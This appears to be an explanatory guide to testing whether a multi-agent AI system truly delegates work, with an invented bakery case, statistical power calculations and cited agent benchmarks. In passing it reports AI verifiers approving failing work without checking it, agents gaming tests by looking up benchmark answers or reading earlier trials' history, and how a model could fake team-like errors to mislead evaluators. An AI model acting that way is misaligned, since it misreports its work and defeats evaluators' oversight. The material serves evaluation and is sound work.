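| Text-only | Nobody | 2% | 2% |
| Text-only | Lawyer | 2% | 2% |
| Text-only | Bookkeeper | 2% | 2% |
| Sampling | Nobody | 58% | 58% |
| Sampling | Lawyer | 59% | 59% |
| Sampling | Bookkeeper | 59% | 59% |
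| Divided | Nobody | 66% | 70% |
| Divided | Lawyer | 80% | 70% |
| Divided | Bookkeeper | 66% | 84% |

The effect specific to the lawyer is

gain in clauses found − gain in billing errors found

The difference is 14 − 0 = 14 points for the divided system and 1 − 1 = 0 points for the sampling system. In the sampling system, tokens used under the lawyer's name only produce another general answer. Each percentage is based on only 100 errors, so the bakery should repeat the runs before relying on a difference of a few points.

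The shape of the curve alone doesn't show whether a system does the task. A system that does real work will also have a flat curve if the task is so easy that it finds everything with the smallest budget, or if it leaves the extra tokens unused, as Gemini did with much of its thinking budget. The bakery should therefore record how many tokens each system uses. A text-only system can have a rising curve if a judge model gives higher marks to longer, more detailed advice, which can be prevented by counting the planted errors each system finds instead.

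**The sampling curve** levels off because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of K answers have a correlation of ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, five answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a very large number are worth no more than two. This is only a rough guide to a majority vote, but it explains why further samples add less and less. A real team of similar agents can level off for the same reason. Sampling can also keep improving for longer if a program can recognise a correct answer, because one correct attempt is then enough. And if most of the model's answers share the same mistake, more votes make that mistake more likely to win.

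The divided curve may fail to rise even when the specialists work as claimed. The lawyer may already have read the whole contract, or the planner may leave the lawyer's additional findings out of the report. More time for the lawyer could also help the bookkeeper, since the contract may contain the agreed prices. Before running the test, the bakery should decide which errors each specialist ought to affect. Removing the lawyer would show whether the system depends on it.

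Even a clear specific effect shows only that the system divides the work, not that it has separate agents, because a single model switching between the two roles could produce the same curve.

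## Handoff records and errors that only separate agents would make

An evaluator cannot always tell from a transcript whether separate agents or a single model did the work, and so needs other evidence. The software that runs the agents can record which ones it started and what each did. The system's errors can also help, because agents that each see only some of the facts make mistakes that a single model with all the facts would not.

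### Records of a handoff

Suppose the bakery's planner asks a lawyer agent for the notice period in the flour contract. If the lawyer is a separate agent, the records should contain:

1. a call from the planner that starts the lawyer agent and gives it the request
2. a separate context for the lawyer, with the request but without the rest of the planner's conversation
3. the lawyer's own tool calls, including one that opens the contract
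4. a result, "90 days", which the software returns to the planner
5. a later step that depends on this result, such as a reminder 90 days before the contract ends

A model that only announces a handoff leaves no call, separate context or returned result. A transfer in OpenAI's software leaves a call, but by default it creates no separate context and returns no result.

A sub-agent can also start and return a result without doing its job. *TeamBench*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark of software and data tasks for a team of three. The planner reads the full requirements, the executor edits the files, and the verifier approves or rejects the result. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the benchmark's own tests, they approved it 49.4% of the time. In some of these cases, the verifier had inspected no evidence, which a list of its tool calls would show.

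Dependence on the result is the hardest of the five to establish. In 792 TeamBench runs, the planner's messages contained on average 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but the executor's tool calls and their results contained only 24%. The executor may have used more than that, because it can follow an instruction without repeating its words. A more direct test is to change the returned result and run the next step again. If the lawyer's answer becomes "60 days" and the planner still sets the reminder for 90, the planner did not use the answer.

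Handoff records are only as reliable as the software that keeps them. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work for different users, logs delegations, messages and tool calls, and does not score runs with missing logs. Separate roles may also exist only as instructions to the model. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which each role has its own session and set of tools, but in the software used for its experiments, the tool limits are mostly written into the prompt, so a model could ignore them.

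Kim, Kim and colleagues compared ways of separating agents' roles. In one condition, prompts assigned the roles, and the agents shared their tools and message history. In another, the operating system enforced the roles, and each agent had its own history. Pass rates did not differ significantly, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when the roles were only prompts and 72 times when the system enforced them, a difference that a check of the finished files would not have shown.

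### MS-Eval

*MS-Eval*, by Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), measures whether a main agent delegates the right work. Its 166 tasks come from areas such as online shops, stock markets and academic research. The sub-agents work much like those in Claude Code.

For every task, the researchers wrote a plan of when to delegate, to what type of sub-agent, and for which job. The plans call for sub-agents in 89 tasks and for the main agent to work alone in the other 77. The benchmark compares each run with the plan:

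- Under-delegation is the share of the 89 tasks in which the agent did not delegate.
- Over-delegation is the share of the 77 tasks in which it did.
- Precision is the share of delegated jobs that match a planned job.
- Recall is the share of planned jobs that the agent delegated.

| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 29.6% | 66.7% |
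| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 46.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.1% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 52.7% | 25.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 29.4% | 10.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol started sub-agents for almost everything. Kimi K3 missed half of the opportunities to delegate but chose better when it did. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the plans, it followed them closely but succeeded about as often as a single agent. On the tasks it solved, its published scores imply that it took about 13% fewer steps than the single agent but cost more than three times as much.

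A match with the plan shows that the main agent assigned the right job, but the sub-agent may still have failed to do it. A judge model labels each job from its description, and an agent loses points if it divides the work sensibly but differently from the plan. Sub-agent failures also spread, and they account for more than half of the cases in which a single agent succeeded and the version with sub-agents failed.

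When a system does better with sub-agents available, the sub-agents may not be the cause. Ding and colleagues compared 1,328 pairs of runs, one with sub-agents available and one without. The version with sub-agents did better in 625 pairs, but in 305 of these the main agent had worked alone. The researchers suggest that the different instructions sometimes led to a more efficient solution. Chance could also explain these results, because the main agent also worked alone in 254 of the 703 pairs in which this version did worse. A vendor who reported only the improvements could wrongly attribute some of them to sub-agents that were never used.

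### Characteristic failures

When the records are missing or the evaluator does not trust them, errors can provide evidence of how the system works. A characteristic failure is an error that a system makes if it works in the claimed way and would not be expected to make otherwise. The idea comes from comparative psychology, where researchers cannot read an animal's reasoning. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking for the errors, biases and limits that distinguish one mental process from another, because several processes can produce the same successful behaviour.

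Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, used this approach with New Caledonian crows. The crows first learned to release food by pushing a platform with their beaks. The researchers then put the platform at the bottom of a tube and gave the crows blocks to drop. A 15-gram block released the food, but a 1-gram block did not. A crow that understood force should prefer the heavy blocks, whereas one that was only trying to make something touch the platform should ignore the weight.

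Only two of the twelve crows dropped any blocks without further training. One dropped 22 light blocks and 12 heavy ones, and the other dropped a single light block and stopped. The crow that stopped and those that had dropped none then learned to drop stones. After that, they chose a heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials, so crows can tell heavy blocks from light ones. Two birds are a small sample, but their errors count against an understanding of force. Their success in getting food would not have shown whether they understood force.

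The same reasoning applies when an expected error never appears. Let a be the probability that a real team makes a certain error on a task, and b the probability that a single model does. After n independent tasks without the error,

odds of a real team = odds before × ((1 − a) / (1 − b))ⁿ

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.02, ten tasks without the error reduce the odds to 13% of their earlier value, while a single occurrence would multiply them by ten. If the team is good and a is only 0.05, the same ten tasks reduce the odds only to 73%. It is therefore best to look for errors that even a good team cannot easily prevent.

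### Tasks that divide the facts

Agents that hold different facts must communicate to reach the right answer, and they often fail to. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced tasks of this kind, which psychologists call hidden profiles, in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. Every member receives some shared facts that favour a wrong choice. Each member also receives private facts, and the group can identify the right choice only by combining them.

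Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench from 65 hidden profiles. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. The private facts are:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
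- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the only safe choice, but no agent can work this out alone.

| | Facts divided, before discussion | Facts divided, after discussion | All facts available |
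|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | – | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Divided teams scored about 51 points lower on average than one agent with all the facts. This gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work, because the researchers made the shared facts misleading on purpose and chose most tasks from those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without the private ones. The models are also older. Still, the gap is too large to attribute to chance, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's small debating agents showed a similar one.

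*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out that asking the same agent repeatedly will not gather the clues that other agents hold.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, found a gap on computing tasks too. They divided data among 2 to 100 agents, which had to find a maximum, calculate running totals or sort a list, among other things. The amount of data grew with the size of the team. In the table, each cell gives the success rates of GPT-OSS-120B, first as a single agent with all the data and then as a team:

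| Agents in the team | Combining partial results | Exchanges between neighbours | Exchanges among all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0.0% |

The team's success rate is the share of its agents that submit the right answer, so part of the gap may come from agents that never received an answer another agent had already found. That failure might not matter to a customer who needs only one answer.

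The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. In one run, an agent submitted an answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. In another, 100 agents gave 12 different answers to the same question. An evaluator can predict such errors by working out which answer follows from each incomplete set of facts. If a team repeatedly gives the answer that would be right if there were no warning about the dam, the agent that had the warning probably didn't pass it on.

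A team of agents can also answer correctly after losing information. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided reliable facts about patients among several agents. The teams' reconstruction of the facts was about 34% worse than that of a system that had all the facts, but their answers were only 7 to 12% worse. The question often didn't depend on the missing facts. Evaluators should therefore ask a team to list its pooled facts as well as answer the question.

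### Why a single model would not show the gap

When a single model writes the lines for all four people in the evacuation task, it has the facts about the river, the dam, the truck and the fire in its context. The model can combine these facts before any character speaks, so it should be about as accurate as one agent given all of them. The answer does not depend on the characters sharing what they know, though they may appear to do so.

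Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this difference in *Is this the real life?* with two older models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In one condition, a single model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote their entire conversation. In another, two agents each played one character and knew only that character's goals and secrets. The characters achieved their goals significantly more often when a single model wrote both parts.

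In a third condition, two agents could see each other's information. They found a mutual friend about as well as the single model did, so the lack of information explains the gap on that task. They still did worse at bargaining. The single model's characters always reached a deal, while separate agents often left when agreement seemed unlikely. If every negotiation ends in a deal, that is another sign that one model may be writing both sides.

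### Removing a specialist or blocking its messages

An evaluator can also remove an agent, an extreme version of varying one specialist's budget, and measure how the system's score changes. With Gemini 3 Flash on 155 TeamBench tasks, adding the planner raised the average score by 2.4 points, while removing the verifier raised it by 5.5. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed TeamBench runs from six models on 28 tasks and found that the pass rate fell by 11 to 14 points without the planner and by 11 to 12 without the verifier. The two analyses used different models, tasks and scores, so one system's result may not hold for another.

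The reanalysis also found a case where the grader favoured the team. The full team passed 35.4% of the tasks, compared with 15.9% for a single agent with all the requirements. But many single agents had failed only because they did not write the sign-off that the verifier normally writes. When the researchers ignored missing sign-offs, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

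As with a specialist's budget, the effect of removing an agent shows that its role matters, but not that a separate agent fills it. The test is stronger if only the removed agent had access to a certain fact. For example, without the agent that knows about the dam, the evacuation team should no longer mention the dam. If the team still mentions it, and nobody could have guessed the fact, the information reached the system another way.

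Blocking the messages between agents gives a similar test for teams that have learned to cooperate. Without messages, even excellent agents should fall back to their accuracy before discussion, which was between 8% and 22% in HiddenBench, while a single model that has all the facts would keep its high score. This test is useful because good teams may stop making the errors characteristic of separate agents, so a high score with divided facts is weak evidence against a real team. When Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent disclose all its facts at the start, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even without full disclosure, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% when each agent had to share one or two facts and give a reason against the leading choice.

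A capable model could imitate these errors by working out what an uncooperative team would have concluded and giving that answer. Comparative psychologists have faced the same problem. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes Gordon Gallup's objection to an experiment with pigeons, that training one species to mimic another's behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour arose in the same way. An AI model that imitates the errors, however, has to give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. A vendor would gain from this only if it expected evaluators to look for the errors. To imitate a team with blocked messages, the model would also need to know when the evaluator had blocked them. Records from software the vendor does not control are the best protection against deliberate imitation.

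### Agents that mirror their partners

Separate agents may also lose track of their roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's agent. In one, an agent booking a hotel room for a customer began to speak like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The share of conversations with such mirroring ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model, and averaged 32.8% for reasoning models. The mirroring typically began after seven or more turns. A structured reply format reduced the share to 9%.

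The researchers looked for mirroring only in the conversations that ended in a completed transaction, about 93% of the total, so a grader that checked only whether a booking existed would have missed all of the mirroring they found.

Mirroring is weak evidence of separate agents, because the researchers did not compare these conversations with ones written entirely by a single model. Agents that share a conversation can also mirror each other, as the triage agent from the first section may have done. A lack of mirroring is also weak evidence against a team, since some models rarely mirror others.

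### Details that a sub-agent's summary leaves out

If a sub-agent reads a source and the main agent sees only its summary, the main agent may miss some details. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, had agents answer questions from a collection of files that included unreliable records, which lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it mentioned the missing reference in all 180 runs. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read them as a sub-agent, its reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. With another set of unreliable records, the numbers were 179 and 55.

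Control conditions helped to separate the effect of a weaker reader from that of delegation:

- With only genuine records, delegation caused no wrong answers in 180 runs each of Claude Code and Codex.
- With the second set of unreliable records, an equally capable sub-agent led to no wrong answers in Claude Code and one in Codex. Weaker sub-agents led to 20 and 44.
- The researchers could give the sub-agent exactly the same question as the main agent only in their own test software. In the commercial products, the wording of the main agent's request may therefore explain part of the effect.

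The missing details do not explain every wrong answer. With the first set of records, the main agent still answered wrongly in 21 of the 96 runs where the summary kept the warning.

If a vendor says that a cheap sub-agent reads the sources, an evaluator can plant small warnings in the sources and count how many reach the final report. If none is ever missing, the main agent may have read the sources itself. The test is less useful when the sub-agent is as capable as the main agent, because such a sub-agent may also leave out very little.

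### Errors that two reviewers share

How much a second reviewer helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two reviewers' errors. If each misses a fault with probability p, the probability that both miss it is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, this is 0.04 when ρ = 0, 0.12 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.20 when ρ = 1. In the last case, the second reviewer adds nothing. To measure ρ, the bakery can plant faults in a set of contracts, have both reviewers examine them separately, and rearrange the formula:

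ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

With 100 planted faults and p = 0.2, the bakery should expect about 4 faults to get past both reviewers if their errors are unrelated and about 12 if ρ = 0.5. With only 20 faults, the expected numbers are about 1 and 2, which are too close to tell apart.

A positive correlation doesn't prove that the reviewers are really one agent, because some faults are harder for everyone. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and two reviewers working independently each miss 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 20% of all faults, and both miss the same 6.25%, so ρ is 0.14. The bakery can reduce this effect by calculating ρ separately for faults of similar difficulty.

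Copies of the same model may share many more errors even when they run as separate agents, but their errors don't always coincide. Wang and Mannby compared the questions a weaker model got wrong when it read the files alone with those the whole system got wrong when that model was its sub-agent. The correlation, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.16 in Codex, and about 0.14 and 0.01 in two tests of Claude Code. Two reviewers may therefore use the same model even if their errors are weakly correlated, and strongly correlated errors don't prove that they share a context.

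## A worked test for a system that claims to be a team

In the first section, text from one model scored five out of five as the work of a team of specialists, although nobody had opened the bakery's contract. A better test makes every point depend on the folder's contents. The bakery's folders, budgets and scores are invented, but the formulas are standard and the findings of named studies are real.

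### Deciding what "team" means

The vendor sells a planner, a lawyer and a bookkeeper who work together. That could be a claim about any of the following:

- **A good result:** the system finds the problems in a supplier's folder and records them correctly, whatever its design.
- **Real delegation:** the lawyer reads the contract, the bookkeeper reads the invoices, and the planner uses what they report.
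- **Independent review:** the lawyer's opinion of the contract does not depend on what the planner has read or already believes.

The bakery should settle this before it builds anything. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61% treated the ability they tested as a composite of others. It recommends measuring each component separately. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, gives the same advice and also recommends fixing the definition in advance. Agent evaluations are outside its scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them and refers readers to Zhu and colleagues' checklist for the rest.

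### Folders in which each role leaves a trace

The bakery prepares 100 folders for imaginary suppliers. Each holds one harmful clause and one billing error, much like the planted defects in OverclaimBench. To pass a folder, a system must make three changes to the records and no others:

| Role | Required change | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Mark the harmful clause | The contract, which only the lawyer's account can open |
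| Bookkeeper | Enter the overcharged amount in the ledger | The invoices, which only the bookkeeper's account can open |
| Planner | Put the last day for giving notice in the calendar | The end date is in the calendar, but the notice period is only in the contract |

The notice period is an unusual number, such as 47 days, so a planner that enters the right date almost certainly received the number from the lawyer. A program checks all three changes by comparing the records before and after the run.

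Another 20 folders contain a fair contract and correct invoices. Without these sound folders, an agent that objected to every contract would look careful. Anthropic warns of a similar problem: if a test only rewards searching, developers may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. An empty reply could pass in τ-bench, but it fails here because even a sound folder needs a calendar entry.

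Before it tests any agent, the bakery writes a short program that makes the correct changes in every folder. Zhu and colleagues recommend such a solver because it proves that the tasks are possible. It can also expose broken tools, provided that the bakery looks at the records. In AgentDojo, another agent benchmark, a tool for editing scheduled payments ignores a request to stop a payment from recurring and still reports an update, according to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*

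Trial runs can reveal tasks that are too easy. In CVE-Bench, agents kept passing one kind of attack, which required the target website to contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact the server themselves. Success rates fell by 10% when the developers closed this shortcut.

The instructions must mention everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a task's instructions could leave out where to save a script, even though the tests checked one particular location. The bakery should therefore name the calendar and explain how to count the notice period. It should also accept either a highlight or a comment as a mark on the clause.

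Some systems may understand the contract but fill in the ledger wrongly. Bean and colleagues suggest testing such skills on their own, so the bakery adds a few practice tasks in which the system is given the answer and only has to record it. Finally, the bakery restores each folder, including its edit history, after every run. Anthropic once found Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

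### Four systems with the same voices

The bakery compares four systems. All of them write as a planner, a lawyer and a bookkeeper, so their messages give no clue to their design:

- **Text-only:** one model that sees the request but not the folder, and has no tools.
- **One model with tools:** a single agent that holds all three accounts.
- **Team with shared context:** three agents with one account each, which all see every message and tool result.
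- **Team with separate contexts:** three agents with one account each, which see only their own work and what the others send them.

The text-only system would always fail if it could not change the records, so its score would not measure how easy the answers are to guess. The bakery therefore lets it fill in a form, and software copies its answers into the records. If it still fails, it does so because it does not know what is in the folder. A do-nothing agent also runs once on every folder and should pass none.

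The bakery's text-only control receives no documents, so it tests whether a system can pass without reading anything. A text-only control could instead receive the documents. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives its control without tools the same starting data as the full agent, but the control commits to one action and never sees the result. Comparing the two measures what tools and repeated attempts add.

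All the systems use the same model and at most 40,000 tokens per folder. They should also run in the same evaluation harness. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks to a common harness. On τ-bench's shop tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from the published 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. If the vendor's team ran in one harness and the single agent in another, a gap of that size could come entirely from the harnesses rather than from teamwork.

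The team and the single agent can have different instructions. NAAIMES distinguishes scoring, which should always be the same, from prompting, which may need to suit each system if the aim is to find out what it can do. A vendor may have spent months on its team's prompts, so the bakery should work hard on the single agent's prompt too.

### Changing the lawyer's working conditions

Passing the folders shows that a system gets good results, but not how. To test the other two claims, the bakery runs the 100 folders with errors again under three altered conditions:

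1. The lawyer gets 20,000 more tokens. The text-only system and the single agent get the same number, with an instruction to use them for the lawyer's work.
2. The bakery removes the lawyer. In the two teams, this also removes the only account that can open the contract. In the other two systems, it only deletes the lawyer from the prompt.
3. The planner's inbox contains a message from the supplier which falsely states that the bakery's own solicitor has already approved the contract.

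The third condition tests whether the agents are independent. The planner has to read the inbox, so if the system is a single agent or a team that shares all its context, the message is also in the lawyer's context. A lawyer with a separate context sees it only if the planner passes it on.

Separate contexts should also cause an error that the bakery calls a lost notice period. The lawyer may read the notice period but leave it out of its report, and the planner will then enter the wrong date. This error should be less common in the other two systems that use tools, because the contract is still in context when the model fills in the calendar.

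The bakery writes down its predictions before the first run, so that it cannot adjust them to fit the results:

| Claim | Expected if the claim is true | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | Passes far more folders than the text-only system, and at least as many as one model with tools | Scores near the text-only system, or clearly below the single agent |
| Real delegation | More tokens for the lawyer help it find clauses but not billing errors. Without the lawyer, the system finds no clauses. The software's records show that it started a lawyer agent | Both kinds of error respond equally, or removing the lawyer changes nothing |
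| Independent review | The supplier's message makes no difference to the clauses found. Some notice periods get lost | The system finds fewer clauses when the message is in the inbox |

### How many folders the test needs

The team costs more than a single agent, and the bakery would pay the difference if the team passed 60% of the folders and the single agent 45%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference between two equally good systems. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula:

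N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The pass rates are p₁ and p₂, and σ² measures how much the difference between the two systems varies from folder to folder:

σ² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two systems' results on the same folder. If each system gets its own folders, ρ is 0, and

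σ² = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.4875

N = 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.15² ≈ 170

The bakery would need about 170 runs of each system, on 340 different folders.

Giving both systems the same folders reduces this number, because some folders are hard for everyone and that difficulty cancels out in the comparison. With ρ = 0.5, σ² falls to 0.244 and N falls to about 85. Among those 85 folders, the bakery would expect about 18 that only the better system passes and 5 that only the other passes. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, the remaining folders, which both systems pass or both fail, don't help show which system is better.

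A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, which implies a correlation slightly above 0.5. But those comparisons involved models answering questions rather than agents using tools, so the bakery should check the figure in a small pilot.

Kotawala also warns against the common mistake of multiplying by 1 − ρ the result of a formula that counts the variance of only one system. Here that would give 43 folders, about half of what the bakery needs. An easy check is to set ρ to 0 and see whether the calculator returns 170.

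Smaller differences need far more folders. The bakery would need about 765 to tell 60% from 55% with the same correlation. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) gives an example of a test that is too small. With 60 shared tasks, at least six must change in the same direction, and none in the other, before the result is significant. A method that truly fixed 5% of the tasks would have reached that threshold only 7.9% of the time. Detecting that improvement reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

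Exposing a system that only writes text takes far fewer folders. If a vendor claims a pass rate of 60% and the claim is true, the chance that the system fails five folders in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A customer who suspects that the system never opens the documents can therefore start with five folders and build the other 95 only if it passes some of them.

The same system can also score differently from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied when the model was set to always choose its most likely next word. With only 100 folders, scores would vary about twice as much.

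Repeating each run reduces the noise between runs but not the noise from the choice of folders. If each source accounts for half of σ², running every folder three times reduces the number of folders needed from 85 to 57 but doubles the number of runs per system from 85 to 171. That is worthwhile only if making a folder takes much more time or money than running one.

The bakery settles on 100 folders with errors and names one main comparison in advance, the separate team against the single agent. If it gave three comparisons equal weight and divided the 5% risk among them, it would need about 113 folders. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

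### Reading the results

These are the invented results on the 100 folders with errors. The fourth column gives the change in clauses and in billing errors found when the lawyer has more tokens, and the next two give the number of clauses found under the other two conditions:

| System | Folders passed | Clauses found | More tokens: clauses / billing errors | Clauses without the lawyer | Clauses with the supplier's message | Lost notice periods |
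|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 0 | 2 | 0 / 0 | 2 | 2 | – |
| One model with tools | 55 | 70 | +5 / +5 | 69 | 54 | 3 |
| Team, shared context | 57 | 71 | +12 / 0 | 0 | 55 | 4 |
| Team, separate contexts | 63 | 76 | +12 / 0 | 0 | 75 | 12 |

**The text-only system's** results support none of the claims. It guessed two clauses correctly but passed no folders, so the answers are hard to guess and the baseline for the other scores is zero.

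The results for **one model with tools** support the claim of a good result. They do not support the claim of delegation, because extra tokens helped the system equally with both kinds of error, and removing the lawyer from its prompt made almost no difference. Its legal opinion was not independent either, since it found 16 fewer clauses when the supplier's message was in its context. A vendor could honestly sell this system as a tool that checks contracts and invoices, but not as three specialists.

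**The team with shared context** did about as well. Its lawyer did separate work, because giving it more tokens improved only the clause results, and the team found no clauses after the lawyer was removed. This is evidence of delegation if the software's records show that a lawyer agent ran. But the supplier's message made this team miss as many clauses as the single agent did, so the lawyer was not an independent reviewer.

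**The team with separate contexts** showed evidence of delegation and, at least for this message, independent review. Its lawyer found 75 clauses with the message and 76 without it. The team also lost 12 notice periods, the error that the bakery had predicted. A different trick, such as a false statement in the contract itself, might still have worked, and agents that run on the same model may share other errors.

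These results do not show that the separate team performs better than the single agent. The team passed 17 folders that the single agent failed, and failed 9 that the single agent passed. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 17% of the time. The bakery would need about 310 folders to detect a true difference of eight points.

Kotawala expresses this as a resolution ratio, the number of tasks in the test divided by the number needed. Here it is 100/310, or about 0.32. A ratio below 1 means the test is too small to detect a gap of this size, not that the systems are equal. A bakery that only wants correct records should therefore choose the single agent if it is cheaper, while one that worries about misleading suppliers has a reason to pay for the separate team.

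The bakery should also publish how the four systems did on the 20 sound folders, what each run cost, and which predictions failed. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide from NIST, the US standards institute, in January 2026, gives analysis and reporting their own section, alongside choosing and running the tests.

### What stricter tests cost

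The complete test takes 1,680 runs, because each of the four systems works through 120 folders and then 100 folders under each of the three altered conditions. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 per run. At that average, the bakery would pay about $3,100, though the models in that study differed in price by a factor of more than 100.

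People's time may cost more. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for it, setting up one existing benchmark could take one person a week. The bakery also has to write the folders. If each takes half an hour, 120 folders take 60 hours. That makes little sense for one flour contract, but it is more reasonable for the vendor or for an evaluator who tests the product for many customers.

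Stricter tests can also fail good work, such as a correct date that the single agent found in an old supplier letter instead of the contract. Like Anthropic, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers of coding agents, advises against requiring a rigid sequence of tools for complex tasks. The bakery avoids most of this problem by using only the final records to decide whether a folder passes. It checks who opened which file only to judge the claim of delegation, because that claim is partly about how the work was done.

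A customer who wants advice may not need the calendar entry or the ledger entry. Suppose a model that receives the whole folder as text and answers once names 68 of the harmful clauses for a quarter of the price. If it could not write to the records, it would fail every folder, but that would only show that it is not an agent. The bakery should then give it the same form as the text-only system or drop the required changes. Price also matters in the comparison, so Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost. On one science benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini scored the same 30% as GPT-5 at about a fifth of the cost.

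The most lasting harm comes when developers train for the test. NAAIMES notes that automated grading favours whatever a program can score easily, even if that is only a stand-in for the ability that matters. If the bakery gave points for each sub-agent, vendors could start sub-agents that do nothing useful. If vendors knew about the supplier's message, they could tell their agents to ignore messages about approval, and the lawyer would seem independent until somebody tried a different trick.

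Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score is evidence of an ability only as long as an agent needs that ability to succeed. A test can meet this condition when it is new and later stop meeting it, even if the tasks and the grader don't change. Agents may also find the answers themselves. Kapoor and colleagues discovered agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

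The bakery should therefore keep its folders private and write new ones for each round, with different kinds of clauses and different misleading messages. It can then run the same system on old and new folders of similar difficulty. Shao and colleagues measure this kind of inflation as the score with a shortcut minus the score without it. If a system passes 80% of the old folders and 58% of the new ones, the bakery should report 58%.
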